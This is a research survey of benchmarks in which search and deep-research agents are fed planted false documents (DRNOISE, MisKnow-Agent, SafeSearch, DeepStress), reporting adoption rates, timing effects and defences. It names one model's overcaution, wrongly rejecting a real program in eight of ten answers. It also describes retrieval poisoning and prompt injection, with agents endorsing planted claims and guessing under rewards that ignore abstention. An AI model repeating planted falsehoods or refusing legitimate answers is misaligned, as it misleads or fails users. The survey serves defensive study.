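Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found a similar gap between finding evidence and using it. Their agents searched the roughly 100,000 documents of BrowseComp-Plus, but the false answer came from the model's own earlier guess, replayed in the conversation. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of answer-bearing documents by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (confidence interval −5 to 6). Giving the agent a decisive passage helped far more, raising accuracy by 51.0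 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. Even so, Nemotron ran out of searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs that had the decisive passage.

### Changing the instructions, the source and the access to evidence

*DRNOISE* then changed one part of the noisy test at a time, again using GPT-5.4 and apparently one run per change.

| Change to the noisy condition | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
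|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1 |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8 |
| The same, with two supporting records required | 64 | 21.0 |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7 |
| Direct true report replaces one chain of records | 63 | 35.8 |
| All records supplied without searching | 91 | 8.0 |

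The general instruction told the agent to make sure that the retrieved documents supported its answer and to keep searching for confirmation. It helped only a little, perhaps partly because the false article does support the planted answer, so an agent can follow the instruction and still be wrong. The more specific instructions warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to trust the underlying records in a conflict. These recovered most of the lost accuracy, but they nearly describe the false article, so the researchers treat them as a test of whether GPT-5.4 can recover, not as a fair trial of a defence.

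Moving the false claim to a forum post cut deference by 30 points. The post was also hedged, so its uncertain wording may account for some of the drop. An official audit report was no more persuasive than a trade article. Searches returned the false document in at least 94 of 100 runs for each of the three kinds of source, so how often the agent found it cannot explain much of the difference in deference.

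The 91 percent in the last row is GPT-5.4's score when it received every record at once, along with the false document. Without the false document, it solved all 100 tasks. Since it failed only nine tasks with the false document, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 on which the searching agent had switched to the planted answer. So GPT-5.4 can usually reconcile the records with the false document when it has everything at once. During a search, it receives the records a few at a time, among other documents, and may already have settled on an answer when the decisive record arrives.

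The effect isn't limited to one search method or agent design. The main tests used dense retrieval, which matches documents by meaning. With BM25, which matches words, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 clean tasks, and it switched to the planted answer on all 23. Those tasks are a different and much smaller set, so the 100 percent rate doesn't show that BM25 makes agents more gullible. In MiroFlow, a research system that splits work between a main agent and a sub-agent, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70 to 22 percent. This 48-point drop is smaller than the simple agent's 66-point drop, but it comes from one pair of runs with different limits on searching, so it is weak evidence about which design is better.

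### The risk of stopping too soon

*DRNOISE* includes a simple mathematical model of these failures. Suppose an agent has seen the false document but nothing yet that refutes it. Let $r$ be the chance that it finds a refutation before it stops searching. Let $\delta_0$ be the chance that it gives the planted answer if it does not find one, and $\delta_1$ the chance that it does so even after finding one. The total chance of giving the planted answer is

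$$d=(1-r)\,\delta_0+r\,\delta_1.$$

For example, if $r=0.5$, $\delta_0=0.9$ and $\delta_1=0.2$, the risk is 55 percent. A more persistent agent with $r=0.8$ would reduce it to 34 percent. An agent that still had $r=0.5$ but never ignored a refutation, so that $\delta_1=0$, would reduce it only to 45 percent.

To put a limit on $r$, the researchers suppose that a refutation takes $m$ stages. The agent might first need to learn Orison's vendor code, then which shipments were Orison's, then that one of them was late. Before each stage the agent stops with probability at most $s$, and if it continues, its next search makes progress with probability at least $p$. Now take an agent whose every search succeeds ($p=1$), which always gives the planted answer if it stops early and never gives it after finding a refutation. Its only weakness is that it may stop. To avoid the planted answer it has to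 continue $m$ times in a row, so in this worst case the risk is

$$d=1-(1-s)^m.$$

With a stopping chance of 0.2 and five stages, the agent gets through with probability $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, and gives the planted answer the other 67 percent of the time. With a stopping chance of 0.05, the risk is 23 percent. A larger search budget makes no difference once the budget covers the five stages, because the agent stops by choice. If only half of its searches made progress, it would pass more points at which it might stop, and the risk would approach 87 percent even with an unlimited budget:

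$$d_\infty=1-\left(\frac{(1-s)p}{s+(1-s)p}\right)^m .$$

The same agent can have a perfect clean score, so a high clean score guarantees nothing about the noisy condition. The proof uses an artificial task in which the answer depends on the sum of numbers scattered across the records, so the agent can't rule out the planted answer until it has found them all. The agent always finishes the task in the clean condition and considers stopping early only after it has seen the planted answer.

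This proof shows what could happen, but the researchers did not measure $s$, $p$ or $m$ for any real agent. GPT-5.4 clearly does not fit the worst case, in which the agent always acts on a refutation. At least 10 of the 16 noisy runs with a complete chain ended in the planted answer, so $\delta_1$ was well above zero in those runs, and making the agent search longer would not have fixed them.

### How much carries over to the open web

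In every *DRNOISE* task, the document that states an answer directly is wrong. An agent that distrusted all direct answers would do very well, and the two successful instructions encourage that distrust. But on the web, most people look for a page that states the answer, and the page is often right. Suppose that 95 of 100 articles like the one in ProcurementPulse were accurate. An agent that believed them all would be wrong five times in 100 and would do much less searching. The 84 percent deference rate therefore measures how often the agent defers to a direct falsehood once it has found one and nothing equally direct contradicts it, not how often users will get wrong answers.

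When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the right answer, accuracy with the false document present rose from 12 to 63 percent. Part of the gain came from making the tasks easier. The agent still gave the planted answer on 29 (36 percent) of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document. At most 52 of its 63 correct answers were therefore on those tasks, and at least 11 were on tasks it had failed even without the false document. The variant still shows that much of the original effect depends on making the true answer harder to read than the false one, and that a direct true report does not fully solve the problem.

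Tests on the live web are consistent with these results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, and the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. The stories concerned current events that other outlets were likely to cover, such as who had shelled a Ukrainian monastery. By contrast, a journalist quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* invented a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, a subject no one else had written about, and posted it on a personal website. Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the ranking within a day, but Claude did not.

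A model's prior knowledge also affects how often false documents mislead it. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) replaced real brands with invented ones in real search results and asked 12 models for recommendations. With three altered pages, the models recommended the invented brand 82 percent of the time for restaurants and 23 percent for phones and computers, where they have more prior knowledge of the real brands. The companies in *DRNOISE* are fictional, so models have no prior knowledge of them, and the results are more relevant to research on obscure suppliers than on famous ones.

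In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same models on product and service recommendations. One forged result, made to look like an official source and placed first in the list, succeeded in 25.0 percent of cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22.7 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In *DRNOISE*, the same models' deference rates were 72.6 and 98.1 percent. The gap suggests that the *DRNOISE* rates are at the high end, but it doesn't measure the difference between closed and open collections, because the tasks and denominators also differ.

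On the real web, an agent also has to find the false page. In *DRNOISE* the false document competed only with a fixed collection, and it came up in every baseline run. Luo and Chen found that a single altered page fooled their two most vulnerable models in 27 percent of cases when it was the top result, but the same page fooled models in only 1 to 4 percent of cases when it ranked second to tenth. Chen and colleagues found that position made little difference, possibly because their agents could search again, whereas Luo and Chen's models received a fixed set of ten pages. Some agents must also decide which results to open. When Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the answer first in the list, their agents often didn't open it. This failure cannot occur in *DRNOISE*, because its search tool returns the text itself.

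A single false article had equally large effects in an earlier test, *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026). A language model wrote thousands of articles about invented events, and the experimenters placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. Unlike GPT-5.4 in *DRNOISE*, GPT-5 did not search less (it averaged 6.6 tool calls with the false article and 6.5 without it), so the failure can occur without shorter searches. People using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it. The human sample was small and covered only one of the four invented worlds, but it shows that a careful reader could solve these tasks.

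Even true pages can mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added pages that correctly answered a slightly different question, such as who was first announced as the winner of an award when the question asked for the official winner. On three of their four question sets, the added pages appeared alongside real Google results. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over 12 combinations of model and question set, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. The agents switched to the added pages' answer on 6 to 34 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without those pages. These rates, calculated in the same way as conditional deference, are much lower than in *DRNOISE*, but the pages are also easier to reject because an attentive reader can see from the page itself that it answers a different question.

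OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since *DRNOISE*. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones in September 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3. Their agents searched 72,039 real web pages mixed with 770 pages promoting 154 invented brands. With an ordinary prompt, agents that had come across an invented brand endorsed it in 27 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model and on how well the pages disguised the claim. These figures are not comparable with those in *DRNOISE*, because several pages promoted each brand and no set of records established a right answer. But they show that newer models can still be misled by false sources.

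They also cast doubt on how far the gains from better instructions will carry over. A prompt that warned of false evidence cut Kimi-K3's endorsement rate on the most elaborate pages from 35.9 to 18.8 percent, but cut GPT-5.6-sol's only from 46.8 to 42.9 percent. All ten models gave somewhat less useful answers under the warning. Luo and Chen found that a sceptical prompt raised the rate at which commercial models recommended the invented product by 24 points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DRNOISE* cannot show whether its own successful instructions have similar drawbacks, because it has no tasks in which the only direct answer is true. Adding some would show how often an agent that has learned to distrust summaries also rejects a correct one.

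## Full-report tests of whether false conclusions are adopted

A program can grade the short answers in *DRNOISE*. A research report is harder to grade, because a false claim can appear in it without misleading anyone. Three reports on the Tarn Street footbridge might include these sentences:

- "A trade magazine reported that the repair finished under budget."
- "A trade magazine reported that the repair finished under budget, but the audit puts the cost £600,000 above it."
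- "The repair finished under budget, so the council's cost controls worked."

The first sentence mentions the false claim, the second refutes it and the third endorses it. A keyword search would flag all three.

Zhu and colleagues measure endorsement with the false-conclusion adoption rate:

$$\text{FCAR}=\frac{\text{reports that endorse the planted conclusion as their own}}{\text{valid completed reports}}.$$

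The judge, a language model, is told to count a report as an adoption only if the report's own synthesis, conclusion, recommendation or summary presents the planted conclusion as true or as the best-supported answer. A report that attributes the claim to someone else, or calls the evidence conflicting or preliminary, does not count. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates failures in what an agent fetches from failures in what it believes.

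An agent can have a low FCAR without reaching the right answer. The tasks come from DeepResearch Bench and have no answer key, so a report that ignores the planted claim but makes another mistake still counts as a non-adoption.

### The documents and the systems

For each of the 100 tasks in MisKnow-Agent, a language model invented one specific false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. The documents varied in apparent publisher, from prestigious institutes to hobby forums, and in format (paper, blog, news article or social media post). Five models with web search then checked every document, and the researchers kept it only if all five judged its central claim to be misleading. Rejected documents went back for rewriting, which probably explains why so many survived (5,933 of a possible 6,000). People also checked all 100 false conclusions against primary sources, official records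 or peer-reviewed papers.

One task is about how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted conclusion is that a chemistry program gained a setting in 2024 that solves the problem automatically, and that 92 percent of research groups already use it. An agent is unlikely to find a page that denies this, because people rarely write about settings that don't exist. To reject the claim, it has to notice that the program's manual and other independent sources never mention the setting. In *DRNOISE*, by contrast, the records directly contradict the planted answer.

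In a study published in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source systems. ByteDance's DeerFlow passes what it retrieves fairly directly from a researcher to a reporter. WebThinker splits the task into narrower queries, condenses what it reads into notes and drafts the report section by section. Each ran with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro), for a total of six configurations. The standard condition used up to three documents that looked like papers from prestigious institutions. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research.

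### What makes a report adopt the claim

Without a planted document, none of the six configurations produced a report with the false conclusion. A single planted document raised mean FCAR to 54.7 percent. The baseline of zero was expected, since an agent was unlikely to reach such specific conclusions by chance, but it shows that the planted documents caused the adoptions.

| Condition | Mean FCAR, six open configurations | FCAR, Gemini Deep Research |
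|---|---|---|
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents, prestigious source, paper format (standard) | 61.0% | 54% |
| Standard, but medium-authority source | 57.7% | 46% |
| Standard, but low-authority source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Standard, but blog format | 53.0% | 41% |
| Standard, but news format | 44.0% | 34% |
| Standard, but social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

More than three documents made no further difference. Mean FCAR in the open systems was 60.3 percent with four and 58.3 percent with five.

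The effect of authority is easier to interpret than the effect of format. The researchers varied authority by changing the apparent publisher and web address while keeping the quality of the writing the same. Papers, however, were meant to be at least 1,200 words long and posts at most 300, so papers may have persuaded the agents partly by giving more detail.

The position of the planted documents in the search results had little effect on mean FCAR, which was 66.2 percent when they came first and 64.5 percent when they came last. FCAR also did not consistently fall as general capability rose. Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest FCAR in both systems, although it ranks second of the three models on the general capability index that the researchers used.

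Before a report can adopt the claim, the agent's search has to return a planted document. Zhu and colleagues separate the two steps:

$$\text{FCAR}=\text{reach}\times\text{adoption after exposure}.$$

FCAR is reach, the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved at least one planted document, multiplied by the share of those tasks on which the report endorsed the claim. With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a planted document on 72 percent of tasks and endorsed the claim on 76.4 percent of those, for an FCAR of 55 percent. DeerFlow's figures were 94 and 80.9 percent, for an FCAR of 76 percent. WebThinker's FCAR was 21 points lower mainly because its reach was lower. With Qwen3.5-397B, both systems retrieved planted documents on almost every task, and DeerFlow's FCAR was 10 points higher because its reports endorsed the claim more often.

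Averaged over the three models, FCAR was 67 percent for DeerFlow and 55 percent for WebThinker, but the gap is statistically clear only with Intern-S1-Pro. It was five points with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which could easily be chance.

### Why the timing matters

The largest effect came from changing when the documents appeared. In one condition, the researchers put them in the results of the agent's first search. In another, the documents could appear in later searches if they matched the query. In the last, the researchers added them only at the end of the agent's final list of results, just before it wrote its report.

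| When the documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Mean FCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During the research | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

The middle row may understate the risk, because the documents had to match a later query and some runs may never have retrieved them.

An agent that finds the trade magazine in its first search can still find the audit before it starts writing, but an agent that finds the magazine in its last search cannot. WebThinker's results fit this explanation particularly well. It adopted the false conclusion in 28 percent of reports when the false documents came early and in 88 percent when they came last, so it can't have resisted the early documents by recognizing immediately that they were false.

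The result shows that agents have an opportunity to correct themselves, but it doesn't show whether they do, because FCAR measures only the finished report. The agent may have compared the early document with later evidence and rejected it, or the document may have dropped out of its notes. The model may also give more weight to whatever it read last. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to follow the early document with several searches on unrelated subjects. If adoption fell just as much, the agent would be losing the claim rather than correcting it.

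### Two defences and their combination

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow under the standard condition. The first added an instruction to the user's question, telling DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The second used another agent, running on the same model, to search for evidence on each important claim in the finished report. This agent kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest.

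| Defence | FCAR across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60 to 76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37 to 57% |
| Checking agent after the research | 20 to 58% |
| Both | 15 to 62% |

Using the instruction and the checking agent together worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, FCAR fell from 76 percent to 57 percent with the instruction alone, 58 percent with the checking agent alone, and only 62 percent with both. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the planted documents, so it could find them again and treat them as confirmation. With 100 tasks per condition, a difference of four or five reports could be chance, but there is no sign that adding a second defence helped this model.

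FCAR also cannot measure a defence's drawbacks. An agent that called every finding uncertain would get the best possible score, 0 percent, but its reports would be useless. In the brand-recommendation test by Bi and colleagues, the warning that made answers less useful also increased token use by 24.5 percent on average.

### One model in four roles

DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the planted documents, helped to screen them, was one of the three models tested, and judged all the reports. This would be a serious problem if it judged leniently or inconsistently, so two people labelled 300 randomly chosen reports without seeing its verdicts and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge agreed with them on all but one report (99.7 percent). Citation verifiers rarely do so well, but this judge has an easier task because it is given the false conclusion in advance and only has to decide whether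 the report endorses it.

Agreement on the verdicts doesn't rule out that a model is especially likely to adopt a claim from text it wrote itself. If that effect were large, DeepSeek-V4 Pro should have adopted the claim unusually often after retrieving a planted document. It did so 65 percent of the time in WebThinker and 68 percent in DeerFlow, between Qwen3.5-397B (51 and 62 percent) and Intern-S1-Pro (76 and 81 percent). Three models are too few to exclude a smaller effect.

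All three tested models were also among the five screeners, so each had judged every one of these documents misleading when asked to check it. Lack of ability alone therefore doesn't explain their failure during research. But screening was easier, because the screeners had instructions to reject any central claim they could not corroborate, and they searched the ordinary web, where the planted documents did not exist.

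The Gemini results need more caution. Zhu and colleagues could not alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files and left its online search on. Gemini did not have to find the documents, and it could reasonably treat an attached file as one the user trusts. Both differences would tend to raise FCAR. The results show that a commercial product can adopt a planted conclusion even when it can check the real web, but they don't show how often it would do so after finding the same document online.

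### SafeSearch and safe behaviour

A related benchmark, *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), tests whether an agent behaves safely when one of its search results is unreliable. It pairs each of 300 harmless user questions with one unreliable website written by a language model. There are 60 cases for each of five risks: misinformation, harmful advice, biased content, product promotion and prompt injection. A judge model uses a case-specific checklist to decide whether the answer shows the intended harm. The attack success rate is the percentage of runs in which it does.

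The researchers tested each of 17 models in up to three set-ups. In the simplest, the model receives the top results for the user's exact question. In the second, the model can search up to three times. The third is a prototype deep research system from Google that splits up the question, searches, reviews what it found and can search again. The unreliable site appears once, at the end of the first search results. These are the attack success rates for the five models tested in all three set-ups.

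| Model | Single search | Model decides when to search | Deep research prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

Without the unreliable site, the average across all models and set-ups was 0.81 percent. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 deciding when to search, at 4.6 percent. All these models now have successors.

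The overall rates combine results for misinformation and prompt injection. In the deep research prototype, misinformation misled GPT-4.1-mini in 77.2 percent of runs, but prompt injection succeeded in only 9.4 percent, so the model's overall rate of 57.4 percent understates how often misinformation misled it.

The rates would probably be lower on a random sample of cases, because Dong and colleagues kept a case only if Qwen3-8B, a weak model, produced the harmful result with the site and not without it. Of 2,590 candidates, 300 passed. These cases may also be easy for newer models. On 27 product-promotion cases that GPT-5-mini had failed with minimal reasoning, the same model with its normal reasoning failed 30.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent on 108 cases that only Qwen3-8B had failed.

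The judge's verdicts look reliable. Two human reviewers agreed with them on 96 and 98 percent of 200 answers, and five judge models gave overall rates between 45.0 and 47.6 percent on another 500 answers.

SafeSearch also varied the number of searches and when the unreliable site appeared. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide when to stop, raising its limit from three searches to nine left the attack success rate at about 74 percent. When it had to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9 percent with three searches, 43.7 percent with six and 36.7 percent with nine. The deep research prototype, also forced to make nine searches, had a rate of 46.2 percent, higher than GPT-4.1-mini's rate with nine forced searches. The prototype's advantage in the table therefore seems to come mostly from searching more. When the model had to search three times, the attack succeeded more often if the unreliable site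 appeared in the last search than in the first, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

But some of the benefit may come from dilution by ordinary results. Attacks also succeeded less often when a single search returned more of these alongside the unreliable one, even though the agent had no later search in which to correct anything.

An agent can also lower its attack success rate by searching less. *AdaSearch* (2025) trains a model to search only when it needs to. On SafeSearch's harmful-advice cases, the model searched in 80 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for Search-R1, an earlier search agent, and its attack success rate was 15 percent lower. This does not show that the model judged bad pages any better, and searching less would not help with questions it can't answer from memory.

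Dong and colleagues tried several defences. A reminder that websites may be unreliable had little effect. A separate filter using GPT-4.1-mini cut the attack success rate by about half, even though it detected only 44.2 percent of the unreliable sites. As with the screeners in MisKnow-Agent, a model that could often identify a bad source when that was its only task would still rely on it when answering a question.

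### Results for newer models

The closest tests of newer models ask for recommendations instead of long reports, but they too count only endorsements, not mentions. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted product or service, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 percent of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 percent. These averages include techniques that almost never worked, such as hidden text, so the rates for openly visible false claims are higher.

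A model that adopts no false conclusions may be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, without planting anything in the search results. The model wrongly rejected the program or its add-ons in eight of the ten answers.

They also found that Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the planted option in 39 percent of cases with one source, 55 percent with two apparently independent sources and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same source had little effect. In Zhu and colleagues' study, extra documents barely affected the open systems, even though each document came from a different institution, but FCAR for Gemini Deep Research doubled when the number of documents rose from one to three. Both systems that responded strongly run on Google models, so the sensitivity may be specific to those models, though neither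 study tested this.

In Bi and colleagues' test from September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 29.7 percent of cases when the pages only asserted its merits. The rate rose to 51.6 percent when the pages added ratings, certificates and apparent user feedback. A warning prompt cut these rates to 17.2 and 33.3 percent. Each rate appears to come from only about 60 runs. Bi and colleagues also counted "worth considering" as endorsement, which might not count as adoption under FCAR's rule.

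The same researchers used Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B to compare an agent that searched and opened pages over several rounds with one that received a single fixed set of pages. With both models, the searching agent endorsed the invented brand less often, with and without the warning. This held even among questions where both agents had seen a planted page, but the searching agent was not reliably better at identifying what was wrong with the evidence. Turning on explicit reasoning lowered the endorsement rate under the ordinary prompt from 47.8 to 38.1 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3 to 34.2 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Dong and colleagues had found no clear gain from additional reasoning in GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the benefit may depend on the model.

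## Degraded evidence, abstention and later correction

An agent that finds a false article can keep searching for a better source. When none exists, it should say that the evidence is insufficient, but a plain accuracy score counts that response as a failure. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested agents under these conditions by controlling the quality of everything their searches returned.

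### Controlling every search result

DeepStress replaces the search tool with a simulator. Each time the agent searches, a language model (Gemma-4-31B) writes one document of about 100 words in reply. Before it does so, the simulator draws three properties of the document at random, with probabilities that the experimenters choose:

- trustworthiness, meaning whether the source looks credible from its address and style;
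- relevance, meaning whether the document addresses the query;
- factuality, meaning whether its claims are true.

True documents are based on verified evidence supplied with the questions. False documents contain severe errors, such as the paper's example of describing Claude Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer. Untrustworthy documents have URLs from a list of fake and misleading websites and are written like clickbait, but they can still be true. Irrelevant documents are accurate but cover a different subject, such as the siege of Sparta.

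The experimenters degraded one property at a time, to 50 or 0 percent, and kept the other two at 100 percent, which gave seven conditions including the undegraded one. They ran 12 systems in each condition on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, for a total of 33,600 runs. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from a few Wikipedia articles, and BrowseComp-Plus questions are much harder. Six of the systems used GPT-5-nano or GPT-5-mini at low, medium or high reasoning effort. The other six used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which (DR-Tulu) ran both with and without reasoning. These are small models, and much stronger ones are now available.

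Every run ends in one of five outcomes. The agent answers correctly, answers wrongly, abstains, uses up its 100 searches without answering, or produces a malformed response without the required answer tag.

Three annotators checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgments matched the intended trustworthiness 96.4 percent of the time and the intended factuality 85.5 percent. They considered supposedly true documents false in 13 of 69 judgments, so even the undegraded condition probably contains some errors.

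### Untrustworthy, irrelevant and false documents

The table shows five of the systems, with the two question sets combined. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. The remaining runs ended in abstention, an exhausted search budget or a malformed response.

| System | Undegraded | All look untrustworthy | All irrelevant | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
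| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0 / 15.0 | 62.0 / 15.5 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 29.0 / 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 / 30.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 / 28.4 | 40.9 / 20.5 | 11.6 / 33.8 | 11.1 / 59.1 |

Search-R1 did almost as well with clickbait as with credible pages, but only because the clickbait was true. When credible-looking pages were false, it gave a wrong answer 89.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini at high effort relied less on the clickbait. It kept looking for a better source and ran out of searches in 62.7 percent of runs. The simulator had no better source to return, so rejecting the clickbait could only lower its accuracy. The test never combines a dubious source with a false claim, which is where rejecting the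 source would help most.

Irrelevant documents were usually easier to reject than false ones. SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0 percent of runs when every document was irrelevant, but in only 15.2 percent when every document was false. DR-Tulu also gave fewer wrong answers with irrelevant documents, but this was partly because 36.1 percent of its responses were malformed. When the experimenters suppressed its reasoning, malformed responses fell to 3.3 percent and wrong answers rose to 73.9 percent, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

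When half the documents in DeepStress were false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort fell from 81.0 to 68.2 percent correct, and Search-R1 fell from 80.2 to 51.0 percent. These drops are smaller than the 66 points or more that strong models lost when given a single false document in *DRNOISE*. In DeepStress, the true documents answer the query as plainly as the false ones. The simulator also generates each false document separately, so the false documents tend to contradict one another while the true ones agree. An agent that searches several times can pick out the consistent account, which would be much harder if the false documents also agreed.

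### Answers from memory

GPT-5-mini still answered 24 to 31 percent of questions correctly when every document was false. Nearly all of these correct answers were on HotpotQA, where the medium-effort version got 60 percent right. With only false documents, the 12 systems averaged 33.8 percent accuracy on HotpotQA and 0.3 percent on BrowseComp-Plus.

The agents could answer most HotpotQA questions from memory. With no search tool, GPT-5-mini answered 61 to 69 percent of them correctly, depending on effort, but at most 2 percent of those from BrowseComp-Plus. Guessing may also contribute. Without searching, the small AutoRefine model got 59 percent right on questions that compare two things, which often have only two possible answers, and 15 percent on the rest. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that any test of search agents on HotpotQA should include a baseline with no search.

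Newer models need that baseline on harder questions too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models such as MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 on BrowseComp, the source of BrowseComp-Plus. Without tools, they answered about 20 to 45 percent of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The figure would be lower for a single attempt, but the near-zero baseline in DeepStress doesn't hold for every model.

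In the same study, six models then searched a collection from which the experimenters had removed every supporting document. Average success fell to 6.2 percent, compared with 26.1 percent without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a failure, because unhelpful search results seem to have drawn agents away from answers they knew. But an agent that reported finding no support would also lower the success rate, and would be right to do so for a user who wants documented answers. The benchmark's own questions avoid this problem because they depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Every model scored below 2 percent on them without searching.

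### Credit for admitting doubt

Most scoring rules give an agent no reason to admit doubt. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train most leading search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so an agent can gain by guessing but not by abstaining. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) finds the same incentive in benchmarks for agents that carry out tasks.

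Rousseau and colleagues' alternative, the Reliability-Aware Score (RAS), gives credit for abstention when the evidence is poor. For each run, let $\hat\pi_T$, $\hat\pi_R$ and $\hat\pi_F$ be the observed shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual. The reliability of the evidence is their product,

$$\rho=\hat\pi_T\times\hat\pi_R\times\hat\pi_F,$$

and the score is

$$\text{RAS}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a correct answer,}\\ 1-\rho & \text{for abstaining or running out of searches,}\\ 0 & \text{for a wrong or malformed answer.}\end{cases}$$

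If half the documents are false and the rest of the evidence is sound, $\rho=1\times1\times0.5=0.5$, so abstaining scores 0.5. An agent that searched and then always abstained would score the following on average.

| Condition | Reliability | Score for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 1 | 0 |
| Any one property at 50% (three conditions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any one property at 0% (three conditions) | 0 | 1 |

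An agent that always abstains averages 4.5/7, or 0.64, over the seven conditions. This is higher than all six open-weight systems, which average between about 0.15 and 0.55. If the three quality levels are weighted equally instead, the agent scores 0.50 and falls behind three of the six.

Under this formula, an agent whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average by answering and $1-\rho$ by abstaining, so it should answer when $p>1-\rho$. If half the documents are false, it should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. If no documents are sound, guessing never improves its expected score. If all are sound, any guess with a chance of being right improves it, because an honest "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a confident error. GPT-5-mini at low effort abstained in 14 percent of the undegraded runs and got no credit for those abstentions.

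### What the score hides

RAS gives a correct answer a score of 1 even if the agent recalled it from memory and every document was false. This happens often enough on HotpotQA that the score reflects general knowledge as well as caution. Such an answer may well be useful, but the agent has no reliable page to cite for it, and RAS does not evaluate citations.

RAS gives the same credit for running out of searches as for admitting doubt, although running out leaves the user with no answer or explanation. GPT-5-mini at high effort had the highest reported RAS (0.96) when one property was at 0 percent. On average, it ran out of searches in 65 percent of those runs and explicitly abstained in about 2 percent. Without credit for running out, its score calculated from these outcome rates would be 0.29. The low-effort version never ran out of searches, so its calculated score is 0.78 under either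 rule.

That 0.78 is lower than the paper's reported 0.90. At 0 percent quality, all the reported scores for the GPT systems are higher than their outcome rates allow. For example, only 65 percent of GPT-5-nano's runs at low effort could earn any credit, so its score cannot exceed 0.65, but the paper reports 0.83. The open-weight systems' scores roughly match their outcomes.

The reliability term also has weaknesses. If every page looks untrustworthy but is true, $\rho$ is 0 and refusing to answer earns full credit. Rousseau and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an agent should not have to rely on a source that looks unreliable. Using the share of sound documents to measure whether the evidence suffices is harder to defend, because ten true documents among twenty may settle a question, yet abstaining would still earn 0.5.

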